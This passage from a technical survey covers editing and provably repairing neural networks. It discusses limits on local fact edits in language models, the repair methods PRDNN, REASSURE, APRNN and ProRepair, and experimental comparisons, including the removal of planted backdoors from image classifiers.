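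An experiment in Oskin's *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) supports the idea that shared units carry the side effects. Oskin trained a language model with the design of GPT-2 small and wrote a new association into a single spare unit. The target word moved from rank 578 to rank 1 among the model's predictions, while the error on other text rose by a quarter of one percent. A standard editing method raised that error about 40 times as much, even though its goal was only to bring the word into the top ten. Oskin also tested a version of the model whose units never switch off completely. Writing an association into just one of those units affected the output everywhere, and a second edit was needed to confine it.

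### Formal limits on local edits

A fact edit has to change the answer to rewordings of a question without changing the answers to other questions about the same person. *ALOE* (2026) describes this as choosing an address, the set of internal states on which the edit acts. Suppose the overlap p with the edited key is 0.6 for a rewording and 0.5 for a question about the person's employer. A stronger edit moves both answers more, so adjusting the strength cannot change one without the other. The edit has to use a different direction, and the number of directions is limited.

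In the earlier linear example, an edit that adds 1 to w₁ and subtracts 1.33 from w₂ raises the output at x = (1, 0) by 1 and leaves the output at x′ = (0.8, 0.6) unchanged. But it also lowers the output at x″ = (0, 1) by 1.33. With only two weights, no edit can change the output at x without also changing it at x′ or x″.

Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, extends this argument to a linear memory with more features than dimensions. If the keys of the other facts span the whole space, any edit to the memory changes the value returned for at least one of them. Guo presents the result as a conflict between locality and generalisation, but the proof requires only that the edited key return its new value, which is called efficacy here. The proof applies to rewordings only if they produce the same key.

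Guo also derives a limit of about 13 edits for Llama-2 7B, a model with seven billion parameters, and reports that the limits measured on several models were close to the predictions. This number is much less trustworthy than the impossibility result. Halving the allowed disturbance lowers it to 6, and increasing the allowed disturbance by half raises it to 19. The derivation also has the variance of the disturbance growing in proportion to the number of edits, which would make its typical size grow with the square root of that number. With the same inputs, that would give a limit of about 85. The figure of 13 also does not look like a general limit, since most unrelated answers still began the same way after the 2,000 simultaneous edits by Liu, Xu and colleagues described earlier.

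One way to protect old facts is to allow only edits that have no effect on their keys. AlphaEdit, an editing method, restricts its changes to the "null space" of those keys, the directions at right angles to all of them. In theory this preserves the old facts perfectly through any number of edits. *BetaEdit* (2026) measured the disturbance in Llama-3 8B and found that it was above zero and grew with further edits, often beyond that of MEMIT, which lacks this restriction. It attributes this to AlphaEdit's null space being only approximate. This is expected from the counting argument, since keys that fill every dimension leave no exact null space. *KLOD* (2026), which presents another editor built to preserve locality, also reports that the trade-off between edit strength, generalisation and locality remains.

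Other results concern how much damage an edit must do. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) look at the directions in which a layer's internal numbers vary. If those numbers typically vary by 10 in one direction and by 0.01 in another, an edit that adds 0.1 to both equals 1% of the typical variation in the first direction and ten times the typical variation in the second. Their theorem extends this comparison to any direction, assuming that the edit is small and the directions are stable, though they acknowledge that the weak directions drift quickly under repeated edits.

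In one layer of Llama-3.1 8B, the strongest direction was more than 100 million times as strong as the weakest. Relative to the strongest direction, the weakest is comparable in size to the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic, so the weakest directions may be little more than noise. Ren and colleagues do not assume that weak directions carry meaning, and without that assumption the theorem does not show that an edit damages any of the model's knowledge.

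*Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (2025) gives a lower bound on the change in a layer's output. The bound grows with the square of the change in "hyperspherical energy", a measure of how evenly the weight vectors are spread across directions. The proof assumes small edits and inputs at right angles to each other, so it leaves out the overlap that Hu and colleagues blame for interference. An edit that preserves the energy may still do damage, because rotating all the weight vectors together leaves the energy unchanged but can change every output.

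## Proofs: repairs that come with guarantees

A provable repair comes with a mathematical guarantee that it corrects the stated inputs or regions. For a finite list of inputs, this is easy to check by running the repaired network on each one, and fine-tuning that continues until every answer is right passes the same check. A proof is needed to show that a repair corrects a region with infinitely many inputs, that no smaller change would have been enough, or that no repair of a certain kind exists, because running the network cannot establish these claims.

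The main obstacle is the coupling described in the previous section, where a single weight can control both the border of a linear region and the function inside it. Sotoudeh and Thakur note that this makes provable repair of even one layer NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. The methods below avoid this obstacle in different ways and have different drawbacks.

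### Decoupled networks

Sotoudeh and Thakur's method, PRDNN, keeps two copies of the network. The activation copy determines which units are on. The value copy computes the output, but each of its units is on exactly when its counterpart in the activation copy is on, regardless of the unit's own input. Both copies start with the original weights, so together they compute the original function. The repair then changes the weights in one layer of the value copy.

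Since no unit switches on or off, the output at an input x depends on the weight changes in a simple way:

N′(x) = N(x) + JₓΔ,

where Δ lists the weight changes and Jₓ holds the rate at which each weight affects the output at x. This is the first-order rule of the previous section, but here it is exact for changes of any size. It holds for one layer at a time, because changes in two layers would multiply each other.

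A requirement such as "the score for fox squirrel is at least as high as every other score" is a set of linear inequalities in the outputs, and so also in Δ. Finding the smallest Δ that satisfies them is a linear programme, a standard problem with fast and exact solvers. The size of Δ can be measured as the sum of the absolute changes or as the largest absolute change.

Sotoudeh and Thakur work through an example with their one-input network, whose output is −x between 0 and 1 and −1 between 1 and 2. Suppose the output has to lie between −1 and −0.8 at x = 0.5, where it is now −0.5, and between −0.2 and 0 at x = 1.5, where it is now −1. The repair can change the weight into the second unit by Δ₂, the weight into the third unit by Δ₃, and the third unit's constant term by Δ₄. (The first unit is off for positive inputs, so its weight has no effect here.) The outputs become

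N′(0.5) = −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂

N′(1.5) = −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄.

To meet the first requirement, Δ₂ must be at least 0.6. That value lowers the output at input 1.5 to −1.9, so the third unit has to add 1.7 to raise it to −0.2. Raising Δ₃ by 1 adds 1.5 to the output, while raising Δ₄ by 1 adds only 1, so the smallest change is Δ₃ = 1.7/1.5 ≈ 1.133 and Δ₄ = 0. The weight changes add up to 1.733, and no smaller total meets both requirements.

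The repair also changes the output at every other point between 0 and 2. Between 0 and 1 the output is now −1.6x, so it changes almost twice as much near 1 as at the point that needed correcting. Above 1 the output is 0.533x − 1. The output therefore jumps from −1.6 to −0.467 at x = 1, which it did not do in the original network. In an ordinary network, a unit's sum is zero when it switches on, so its contribution starts from zero. Here the activation copy still switches the third unit on at x = 1, but the sum in the value copy is already 1.133 there. Fu and Li object to this discontinuity, which can give two almost identical inputs quite different outputs.

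Sotoudeh and Thakur prove that if the programme has a solution, the resulting repair makes every listed input meet its requirement, and no smaller change to that layer of the value copy would do so. If the programme has no solution, no change to that layer will work. Fine-tuning can't show that a repair is impossible, because a failed run might have succeeded with other settings. But the proof covers one layer at a time, so a repair might still exist in another layer or across several.

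They expect a small weight change to keep the repair local, but the theorem does not show that it does. In the example, the changes Δ₂ = 0.6, Δ₃ = 0.6 and Δ₄ = 0.8 also meet both requirements, and they add up to 2, compared with 1.733 for the smallest repair. They raise the output by 0.8 everywhere above x = 1, whereas the smallest repair raises it by 0.53 near x = 1 and by 1.07 at x = 2. The repair with the larger weight change has the smaller maximum effect on the output, although its jump at x = 1 is bigger (1.4). The effect of a weight change depends on the numbers that the weight multiplies and on what later layers do with the result, and a sum of weight changes does not measure either. In SqueezeNet, the same 100 photographs were repaired separately in ten different layers. Each repair was the smallest possible for its layer, yet drawdown ranged from 3.6 to 39 percentage points.

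### From single inputs to regions

Suppose now that the output of the one-input network has to lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. Four checks are enough to cover these infinitely many inputs. The repair doesn't move the borders of the linear regions, so the output still follows one straight line from 0.5 to 1 and another from 1 to 1.5. A straight line stays within a band if both its ends do. Sotoudeh and Thakur call these ends key points, and here they are 0.5, 1 approached from the left, 1 approached from the right, and 1.5. The point 1 counts twice because the repaired network's output may jump there.

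The band requires Δ₂ to be at least −0.2 at 0.5 and at most −0.2 as the input approaches 1 from the left, so Δ₂ must be −0.2. With that change alone, the output falls from −0.4 at 0.5 to −0.8 at 1 and rises to −0.7 at 1.5. This repair happens to cause no jump. If the lower limit had been −0.79, there would have been no solution, and the method would have proved that this layer can't be repaired to meet the requirement.

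The same argument works with more inputs. A linear function maps the corners of a region to the corners of its image, so if the output at every corner is allowed, the outputs across the rest of the region are allowed too. The argument holds only for piecewise-linear networks, but PRDNN can still repair single points in networks with curved unit functions such as tanh by replacing each curve in the value copy with a tangent line.

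The computation grows with the number of corners. A box in d dimensions has 2ᵈ of them, which is 65,536 for 16 dimensions and about 10²³⁶ for the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit. Chi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, say this growth makes such methods inefficient for high-dimensional data. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired networks only on lines and planes. They repaired an aircraft controller with five inputs on ten two-dimensional planes. Each plane contains infinitely many flight situations, but it has no volume in five dimensions, so a situation drawn at random would almost never lie on one.

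This experiment also shows how translating a safety rule into inequalities can weaken a guarantee. The rule allowed either of two advisories, but a linear programme can't express "either", so at each key point Sotoudeh and Thakur required whichever of the two the network already scored higher. They state that any network meeting this stricter requirement also meets the original rule. That is true at the key points, but between them it is guaranteed only if all corners of a linear region share the same required advisory. Suppose the network chooses the advisory with the highest score. The two allowed advisories score 1 and 0 at one corner and 0 and 1 at the next, while a forbidden one scores 0.9 at both. Halfway between the corners, the allowed advisories each score 0.5 and the forbidden one still scores 0.9, so the network chooses the forbidden one. The published description does not rule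 this case out, though it may never have arisen in the ten planes.

### Patches that stay inside one region

REASSURE, Fu and Li's patching method, adds a patch h to the original network f, so the repaired network computes f(x) + h(x). The patch combines a linear function p, which corrects the output throughout the faulty linear region A, with a support function g, which equals 1 on A and falls to 0 just outside it.

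Flat faces enclose a linear region, so A is the set of inputs that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. For each face, a pair of ReLU units computes a ramp. The ramp is 1 on the inner side and reaches 0 once the input violates that inequality by 1/γ, where γ is a steepness that the user chooses. The support function combines the ramps so that it is 1 when all of them are 1 and 0 when any of them is 0. The patch is then

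h = σ(p + Kg − K) − σ(−p + Kg − K),

where σ is the ReLU and K is an upper bound on the size of p. Inside A, g is 1 and the formula reduces to σ(p) − σ(−p), which is p. Where g is 0, neither σ receives a positive number, so h is 0.

Fu and Li illustrate this with a network that has two inputs between 0 and 1:

f = σ(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + σ(2x₁ − x₂).

The output must lie between 0 and 2. It breaks this rule only in the linear region where both units are on and f = 3x₁ + x₂ − 1. At (0.9, 0.9), for example, the output is 2.6. The patch uses p = −½x₁ − ½x₂, which subtracts 0.9 there and leaves 1.7. With γ = 10 and K = 1, the patch fades quickly outside the region. At (0.98, 0), just outside it, g is 0.8 and the patch subtracts 0.29, while at (0.9, 0) it subtracts nothing.

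The printed patch contains an error. At (0.2, 0.4), a corner of the region, it lowers the output from 0, which is allowed, to −0.3, which is not. The patch p = −⅓(3x₁ + x₂ − 1) does work. It multiplies the output by two thirds across the region, so 2.6 becomes 1.73. The error does not affect the theorems, because a correctly solved linear programme would have excluded the printed patch.

Fu and Li can also find p without listing the corners of the region A. The programme uses the largest value of a linear function on A, and a standard result, duality, turns that maximum into a minimum over a modest number of extra variables. This lets REASSURE work on regions in all 784 pixel dimensions, even though Chi and colleagues class it as a method that depends on corners.

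Fu and Li prove that

- the repaired network meets the requirement throughout the faulty region (soundness)
- a patch always exists, since p can cancel f on the region and put any allowed output in its place (completeness)
- for a large enough γ, the output stays exactly the same in every linear region that does not touch A, and neighbouring regions that met the requirement still meet it (limited side effects)
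- for a large enough γ, no other ReLU network that is linear on A and meets the requirement has a smaller maximum change in output (minimal change).

They also prove that the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the network and the number of faulty regions.

The last two results in the list depend on a "large enough" γ, but Fu and Li leave a lower bound to future work. A user who sets γ to 10 therefore can't tell from the theorems whether that is enough.

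The protection of neighbours is also limited to those that have to meet the same requirement as A. In the example this excludes none of them, because every input has the same allowed range. In a classifier, however, the correct label might be "fox squirrel" in the patched region and "sea lion" in the neighbouring region. The patched network is continuous, so if "fox squirrel" clearly scores highest at the shared border, it also scores highest in a thin strip on the other side, where it is wrong. A steeper patch makes the strip thinner but doesn't remove it.

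"Minimal change" refers to the largest change at any input, regardless of how many inputs change. In the two-input example, the original output exceeds 2 in only about 30% of the faulty region by area, but the corrected patch changes the output almost everywhere in the region. A single extra ReLU unit could instead compute f − σ(f − 2), which caps the output at 2 and changes nothing that was already right. Its largest change is 1, at the corner (1, 1), the same as the patch's. Both repairs are therefore minimal in Fu and Li's sense, but the cap is far more local. The cap works here because the requirement is a simple upper limit.

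When two faulty regions share a border, two separate patches would both act on the border and could over-correct there. REASSURE avoids this by applying the first region's correction to both regions, then adding the difference between the two corrections on the second region. Each patch makes the network larger. For a small aircraft controller with about 3,000 parameters, each repaired region added 66 parameters on average.

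Chi and colleagues' method, PatchPro, instead trains a small patch network for each neighbourhood, meaning all pictures whose pixels differ from a given picture by at most a set amount. A switch checks whether an input lies in a neighbourhood and, if so, adds the matching patch. During training, a verification tool computes an upper bound on how far a wrong label could outscore the right one anywhere in the neighbourhood. The repair is proved once this bound reaches zero. If training reaches its round limit first, PatchPro returns the network without a guarantee. PatchPro also applies patches, chosen by a rule of thumb, to inputs outside all the neighbourhoods. This is meant to make the correction generalise, but it gives up REASSURE's guarantee that outputs elsewhere stay unchanged.

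### Moving features into a safe box

APRNN (Tao and colleagues, 2023) is a step between these methods and more recent ones. According to *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), it changes weights in the last few layers of an ordinary network, without adding a second copy or a patch. Changing these weights could move the borders of linear regions, so APRNN adds conditions that keep each unit in the same state, on or off, at every corner of the specified region. If a unit's sum is linear across a region and positive at every corner, it is positive throughout. The network is therefore linear on the region, and checking the corners is enough.

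The repaired network keeps its architecture and has no jumps. However, the extra conditions exclude many possible repairs, so APRNN may fail to find a repair even when one exists. The number of corners again doubles with each dimension. For a region in 16 dimensions, the linear programme had more than a billion coefficients and took over 10,000 seconds to solve.

Ma and colleagues also object to changing the last layers, because this alters how the network maps its internal features to outputs for all inputs. Their method, ProRepair, leaves the later layers unchanged and trains the earlier ones. For a single faulty input, it first looks for a small box of internal features, near the input's current features, throughout which the later layers give the right answer. It starts with a box around the current features and computes a lower bound on the margin by which the right answer's score exceeds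 the others inside the box. If the bound is negative, it moves the centre to the point in the box where the estimated violation is smallest, and tries again.

For example, suppose a network has two features, h₁ and h₂, and its answer is right when the margin, h₁ − h₂, is at least 0. The faulty input has features (0.2, 0.5), and the box extends 0.1 in each direction, the setting Ma and colleagues use for most tasks. The margin in this box can be as low as −0.5. The centre moves to (0.3, 0.4), then (0.4, 0.3), then (0.5, 0.2), where the margin is at least 0.1 throughout the box. ProRepair then trains the early layers to bring the input's features towards (0.5, 0.2). Once the features are within 0.1 of that point, they lie inside the box and the output must be right. This is Ma and colleagues' first theorem, and it relies on the later layers staying fixed, since changing them could stop the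 box being safe.

For a region of inputs, ProRepair bounds the output of the whole network over the region. It encloses the function of each unit between straight lines. If a ReLU's sum can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, for example, the upper line is (z + 1)/2, which allows an output of 0.5 at z = 0 even though the true output there is 0. Such bounds are always valid, but they can be too loose to confirm that a correct region is correct. ProRepair handles this in a loop:

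1. It uses the bounds to pick the input in each unconfirmed region that looks worst.
2. It repairs those inputs that really are wrong, using the box method.
3. It computes the bounds again and stops if they confirm every region.
4. Otherwise it halves each unconfirmed region, since narrower ranges give tighter bounds, and starts again.

It splits a region along the input with the largest product of range width and estimated influence on the output. It aborts if there are more than 10,000 pieces.

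The second theorem states that ProRepair returns a network only if that network meets the requirement on all the specified regions. Since this approach needs neither corners nor fixed activation patterns, it works in hundreds of dimensions and with curved activation functions. But it does not guarantee that a repair exists, as REASSURE does, or prove when a layer has none, as PRDNN does. If ProRepair fails, a repair may still exist, because the cause may be loose bounds or unsuccessful training. ProRepair also does not guarantee that its change is the smallest by any measure.

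### What a guarantee leaves uncovered

The guarantees of PRDNN, APRNN and ProRepair apply only to the inputs or regions the user specifies, so a network could satisfy their soundness theorems and still be wrong on every other input. ProRepair leaves the later layers unchanged, but training the early layers changes the internal features of every input, including those the network previously got right. The evidence that these methods do little damage elsewhere is therefore experimental.

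REASSURE's guarantee extends to other inputs. If the patch is steep enough, the output stays the same in every linear region that does not touch the patched one. This includes regions where the output is wrong, so the theorem rules out generalisation to them as well as side effects. In tests by Ma and colleagues, REASSURE corrected almost none of the similar faulty images outside the repair set. Attaching the patch at a later layer may let it affect more inputs, but the locality guarantee then no longer holds.

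To prove a repair for more inputs, a user must specify a larger region and know the correct output for every input in it. This can be practical for an aircraft controller, because a rule can give ranges for distance, angle and speed. It is much harder for photographs, because nobody can write down the set of all pixel values that show a fox squirrel. Specifications for images therefore usually cover small changes to particular pictures, such as added noise or the images on a line between a clear digit and a foggy version of it. A proof about such a set does not show whether the repair works on a new photograph of a squirrel.

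### Whether repair loops must end

ProRepair belongs to a common family of methods that alternate between finding counterexamples and removing them. A verifier searches the specified region for an input that breaks the requirement. If it proves that none exists, the repair is complete. Otherwise, the repair step changes the weights so that the network meets the requirement on every counterexample found so far, and the verifier searches again. Each repair could create a new counterexample, so the loop might run forever.

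Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, studied when counterexample-guided repair must terminate. They describe repair as a search for the weights that minimise an objective, such as lost accuracy, under one constraint for each input in the region. A region contains infinitely many inputs, so there are infinitely many constraints, but each round of the repair loop uses only those for the finitely many counterexamples found so far.

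| Model | Must the loop end if the verifier always finds the worst violation? |
|---|---|
| Linear regression, linear classifier, single ReLU unit | Yes, for linear requirements |
| Neural network, unbounded set of inputs | No |
| Neural network, bounded set of inputs | Open in 2023 |

Boetius and colleagues left open the case of bounded input sets, which matters most because specifications in practice have them. They also show that the repair loop may never end, even for linear models, if the verifier stops at the first counterexample it finds, which need not be the worst. Most available verifiers work this way.

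A small example shows how this can happen. Let the output be θ − x, where θ is the only adjustable weight and starts at 0. The output must be at least 0 for every x between 0 and 1, so θ must reach 1. Each repair raises θ as little as possible. If the verifier returns the worst violation, x = 1, one repair is enough. Another verifier might return x = 0.5, so the repair sets θ to 0.5. It might then return 0.75, then 0.875, and so on. The remaining error halves each round, but θ never reaches 1, so the loop never produces a proof. A safety margin solves the problem in this example. If each repair has to bring the output at the counterexample up to 0.01 instead of 0, θ rises by more than 0.01 per round and the loop ends within 100 rounds.

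Boetius and colleagues saw no endless loops in their experiments. Verifiers that stop early often made repair faster, as did falsifiers, which search quickly for counterexamples but cannot prove that none exist. ProRepair limits the number of training rounds and pieces, so its loop always ends, though it may end in failure.

PRDNN and REASSURE need no such loop because they handle all the specified inputs at once. But a user who keeps finding and repairing new faults is running a similar loop by hand. With PRDNN, a second repair can undo the first unless the user includes the old requirements in the new linear programme, and each added requirement makes it more likely that no solution exists. For REASSURE, Fu and Li prove that a later patch does not break an earlier one, again for a steep enough γ and a shared requirement.

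## Controlled tests on image classifiers and aircraft controllers

Most of the guarantees in the previous section cover only the inputs or regions that a user specifies. To find out how a repair affects other inputs, researchers repair a network on some faulty inputs, then test it on others with the same fault and on inputs it got right before the repair. In these experiments, repairs carried over best when all the faulty inputs had a single cause, such as fog, and much less well when they were the assorted errors that any trained classifier makes.

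### Early tests in 2021 and 2022

Sotoudeh and Thakur compared PRDNN with fine-tuning on three networks. One, a handwritten-digit classifier with 88,010 parameters, got 96.5% of clear digits right but only 19.5% of fogged ones. They repaired its last layer on 100 lines of images, each running from a clear digit to its fogged version. Accuracy on 10,000 other fogged digits rose 46 points to 65.5%, while accuracy on clear digits fell 5.9 points. Repairing on only ten lines raised accuracy on fogged digits by 32 points.

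Fine-tuning did either much worse or better than provable repair, depending on the step size. With 100 lines, the larger of two step sizes gained 37.7 points on fogged digits and lost 31.4 on clear ones. The smaller gained 60.0 and lost 3.2, which was a larger gain and a smaller loss than provable repair of the last layer achieved. Provable repair of the layer before lost slightly less (2.4 points) but gained only 42.9. With only ten lines, PRDNN's last-layer repair gained more and lost less than the better fine-tuning run. Sotoudeh and Thakur stress how sensitive fine-tuning is to its settings, and their results support this. However, the results provide no evidence that a guarantee on the repair set makes a repair generalise better.

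The aircraft network had 13,350 parameters and advised a plane which way to turn to avoid another. PRDNN repaired it on ten two-dimensional slices of the input space that contained violations of a safety rule. The repaired network then handled 5,176 of 5,466 unseen violations correctly and introduced no errors on 5,466 points that the original network had handled correctly. Fine-tuning corrected slightly more violations, 5,250, but introduced errors on 650 of the previously correct points.

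That comparison is somewhat unfair to fine-tuning, because the run never finished. Sotoudeh and Thakur stopped it after 1,000 passes through the data, when the fine-tuned network got 181 of the sampled repair points wrong, compared with three for the original network. A more limited version, which trained one layer and stopped early, corrected every unseen violation when applied to either of the last two layers, with drawdown below 1%. But it still left between 10 and 50 of the sampled repair points wrong, more than the original network did. The unseen violations broke the same rule as the repaired ones, so they were about as similar to the repair set as unseen inputs can be.

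For SqueezeNet, the photograph classifier from the start of the report, Sotoudeh and Thakur could measure only the damage:

| Photographs repaired | Drawdown, PRDNN (best layer) | Drawdown, fine-tuning (two settings) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 points | 10.2 and 8.2 points |
| 200 | 1.1 | 9.6 and 9.6 |
| 400 | 5.1 | 13.8 and 11.1 |
| 752 | 5.3 | 15.4 and 13.4 |

The PRDNN column shows the layer with the lowest drawdown out of up to ten. The figures are somewhat too favourable because the same 500 or so photographs were used both to choose the layer and to score it. One percentage point is only about five photographs. Repairing later layers consistently did less damage than repairing early ones. With all 752 photographs, PRDNN proved that two of the ten layers had no repair and ran out of time on another.

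Fu and Li focused on side effects when they introduced REASSURE. They repaired between 10 and 87 faulty regions in a simplified aircraft network. REASSURE broke none of the 79 correct regions they checked and kept accuracy within 0.2 percentage points of the original 97.9%. PRDNN broke up to 8% of those regions, and accuracy fell to between 83% and 90%. After the largest repair, PRDNN had broken none of the checked regions, yet accuracy was only 85.6%, so the damage must have been outside them.

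Fu and Li also repaired 50 hard photographs in AlexNet, an older image classifier they had cut down to ten categories. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 83.1% to 81.3% with REASSURE attached at a late layer, to 68.9% with PRDNN and to 66.9% with fine-tuning. They did not test whether any of these repairs helped with hard photographs outside the repair set.

### Four provable methods on the same digits

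Ma and colleagues ran that test in 2025, comparing ProRepair with three earlier provable methods. Their main network had six hidden layers of 100 units and classified handwritten digits. For each of 15 kinds of corruption, they used each method to repair the network on 100 corrupted images. They then measured accuracy on 9,000 other images with the same corruption and on the ordinary test digits. All four methods corrected their whole repair set every time, so they did not differ in efficacy.

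The table shows six of the corruptions and the average over all 15. Each cell gives accuracy on unseen corrupted digits, followed by accuracy on clear digits, both in per cent.

| Corruption | Before repair | ProRepair | APRNN | PRDNN | REASSURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 23.2 / 96.3 | 81.9 / 94.5 | 56.2 / 93.7 | 30.0 / 89.4 | 23.2 / 96.3 |
| Brightness | 39.9 / 96.3 | 83.5 / 95.3 | 65.8 / 93.6 | 45.3 / 94.8 | 39.9 / 96.3 |
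| Stripe | 54.5 / 96.3 | 78.7 / 95.8 | 67.4 / 92.7 | 60.1 / 95.0 | 54.5 / 96.3 |
| Scale | 60.2 / 96.3 | 85.2 / 94.1 | 71.0 / 91.8 | 68.5 / 90.6 | 60.2 / 96.3 |
| Rotation | 81.4 / 96.3 | 85.4 / 95.7 | 77.8 / 90.6 | 82.1 / 94.2 | 81.4 / 96.3 |
| Shear | 91.1 / 96.3 | 91.5 / 95.4 | 86.1 / 91.7 | 90.2 / 95.5 | 91.1 / 96.3 |
| Average of 15 | 75.3 / 96.3 | 88.1 / 95.6 | 80.3 / 93.4 | 76.7 / 93.8 | 75.4 / 96.3 |

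REASSURE's patches act only in and just around the linear regions of the 100 repaired images, which explains both its perfect score on clear digits and its failure to carry over to unseen images. Hanin and Rolnick's measurements, described earlier, suggest that the nearest border between linear regions in a network with 600 units would typically be less than 0.003 away from an image. Two digits that differ by half the brightness range in just 50 pixels are about 3.5 apart, so almost no unseen image, clear or fogged, falls where a patch acts. Ma and colleagues compare the method to a look-up table.

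REASSURE did appear to gain up to 0.67 points, or about 60 images, on the five mildest corruptions, where the network made the fewest errors. A pool of 1,000 such images would contain fewer than 100 errors on average, so some of the repaired images may have come from the test set. If so, the other methods' scores on those five corruptions are also slightly too high. This does not affect the six corruptions in the table.

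PRDNN gained only 6.8 points on fog in this test, compared with 46 in Sotoudeh and Thakur's 2021 test. The networks differed, and so did the repair sets. In 2021 each item was a whole line of images, from clear to fogged, and the 100 lines gave the solver 16,024 points. Here PRDNN had 100 single images. The same method can evidently generalise much better when the repair set describes the fault more fully.

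Reach and locality did not trade off at a fixed rate in the fog tests, as methods that corrected more fogged digits did not always lose more accuracy on clear ones. ProRepair gained 58.7 points on fogged digits and lost 1.8 on clear ones, APRNN gained 33.0 and lost 2.6, and PRDNN gained 6.8 and lost 6.9. REASSURE lost less than ProRepair, so some trade-off may remain, but ProRepair's 1.8-point loss is small relative to its extra reach. For dotted lines, shot noise and spatter, ProRepair improved accuracy on both the corrupted digits and the clear ones.

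These results are consistent with the formal limits described earlier, because those limits apply to edits of a linear layer whose inputs stay fixed, and ProRepair changes those inputs by training the early layers. It can move the features of a fogged 4 towards those of a clear 4, and the same change is likely to help other fogged digits because the fog distorts them in similar ways. Ma and colleagues also tried a version that aimed for a single feature point, found by following gradients, instead of the centre of a safe box. Accuracy on clear digits stayed high, but the repair worked on fewer unseen images. This suggests that leaving the later layers unchanged protects accuracy, and that using the box helps the repair carry over to more unseen images.

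The comparison leaves out ordinary fine-tuning, so it is hard to say how much the box matters. Like fine-tuning, ProRepair trains by gradient descent, which might account for much of the gain. In the 2021 test, the better fine-tuning run reached 79.5% on unseen fogged digits, close to ProRepair's 81.9%, though it used a different network and many more training images.

Results on one small network also don't reliably predict results on others. Ma and colleagues repeated the test on two more networks, each with nine hidden layers. PRDNN and APRNN had each lost less than 3 points on clear digits on the first network, but averaged over all three networks, PRDNN lost 10.4 points and APRNN lost 9.0. ProRepair lost 1.8 on average.

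Software generated all the corruptions, and each test used the same corruption as the repair. A network repaired for fog may have adapted to the way this software draws fog. The published results do not show how well it would read digits photographed in real fog, or whether the repair made it worse at reading blurred digits.

Ma and colleagues also repaired whole regions of inputs. In one test, they specified a small box of images around a single digit and varied the number of pixels that could change. With 16 pixels, APRNN's repair lowered accuracy on clear digits by up to 20 points, while accuracy stayed steady with ProRepair. They did not test similar faults outside the box. In another test, ProRepair repaired all 36 aircraft networks that broke a safety rule, and APRNN repaired 8. The training and test data for these networks are not public, and Ma and colleagues report no measure of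 the repairs' side effects on them.

### Backdoors

A backdoor is a fault that an attacker plants during training. The attacker adds a pattern, called a trigger, to some training images and usually gives them a false label. The trained network classifies ordinary images well but gives the attacker's label whenever the trigger appears, so the faulty inputs share one cause, as fogged digits do.

Ma and colleagues planted backdoors in 24 networks, using two network designs, four sets of images and three kinds of trigger. They then repaired each network on 50 images with the trigger. ProRepair raised average accuracy on unseen triggered images from about 6% to 73%, at a cost of 1.9 points on ordinary images. The other methods often did badly. The results for one network, which recognised traffic signs and had a faint random pattern as its trigger, are among the most extreme:

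| Method | Repaired images correct | Unseen triggered images correct | Ordinary images correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1.2% | 97.6% |
| ProRepair | 100% | 88.8% | 96.7% |
| PRDNN | 100% | 10.6% | 8.4% |
| APRNN | 100% | 11.8% | 5.4% |
| SEAM | 90% | 55.5% | 80.5% |
| I-REPAIR | 6% | 1.9% | 96.6% |

With PRDNN and APRNN, the network classified all 50 specified images correctly, as the methods guarantee, but it became almost useless. Both methods were at some disadvantage because memory limits allowed them to change only part of one layer in networks of this size. SEAM makes a network forget its training and then recover, and I-REPAIR fine-tunes the weights most closely tied to the errors. Both had the advantage of additional ordinary images, equal to 1% of the training data. Ma and colleagues left out REASSURE because the networks were too large for it.

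How well ProRepair's repairs carried over to unseen images depended heavily on the trigger and the task. When the trigger was a small white square in the corner of traffic signs, one repaired network classified 98.4% of unseen triggered images correctly. When the trigger was a faint pattern over the whole image and the network had to choose among 100 classes, accuracy on unseen triggered images was about 30%. The 100-class networks classified only 71% to 76% of ordinary images correctly before repair, but that explains only part of the difference.

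Some later work uses a looser standard for a successful repair. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents SHARPEN, which estimates how much each unit contributes to an error and then searches for better weights for the units that contribute most. They report that it beat the best competing method by up to 10.6% at removing backdoors, with a typical accuracy loss below 2%. They measure a backdoor by the share of triggered images that still receive the attacker's label, so a repaired network that gives a different wrong label counts as fixed, whereas Ma and colleagues required the right label. The headline comparison also uses a score that combines repair with preserved accuracy, so it does not show how far the repair reached. SHARPEN finds the units responsible for a backdoor by comparing the network with a clean version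 of it, which a user who had one could use instead of repairing the network.

### Sixteen methods on ordinary errors

The inputs that a network still misclassifies after normal training may have nothing else in common, unlike foggy images or images with a trigger. You et al. tested 16 repair methods on such inputs, using five image datasets with a different network for each. The networks ranged from LeNet5, which has 8 layers and classifies digits, to DenseNet121, which has 249 layers and classifies photographs into 1,000 categories. The repair rate measures how far each repair generalised, because the study tested repairs on images that had not been used to make them.

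| | Whole-model methods | Layer methods | Neuron methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative change in accuracy | +0.17% | −0.50% | −1.01% |
| Errors corrected (repair rate) | 14.8% | 6.0% | 7.3% |
| Negative flip rate | 1.9% | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Runs with results | 25 | 6 | 32 |

Even the best group corrected only about one in seven unseen errors. You et al. found that 11 of the 63 runs corrected more than 5% of errors without lowering accuracy. Ten of those 11 used whole-model methods, which retrain or fine-tune the entire network.

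The averages make whole-model methods look safer than they were because they leave out five corrupted runs, all from whole-model methods. You and colleagues marked a run as corrupted, and gave no figures for it, if accuracy fell by more than 10%. Three of the five runs used Editable Training, the method of Sinitsin and colleagues. If each of the five counted as a loss of exactly 10%, the average for whole-model methods would drop from a gain of 0.17% to a loss of about 1.5%, the worst of the three groups. Including these runs might also lower their high repair rate. The figures for layer methods are uncertain too, because they come from only six runs of two methods.

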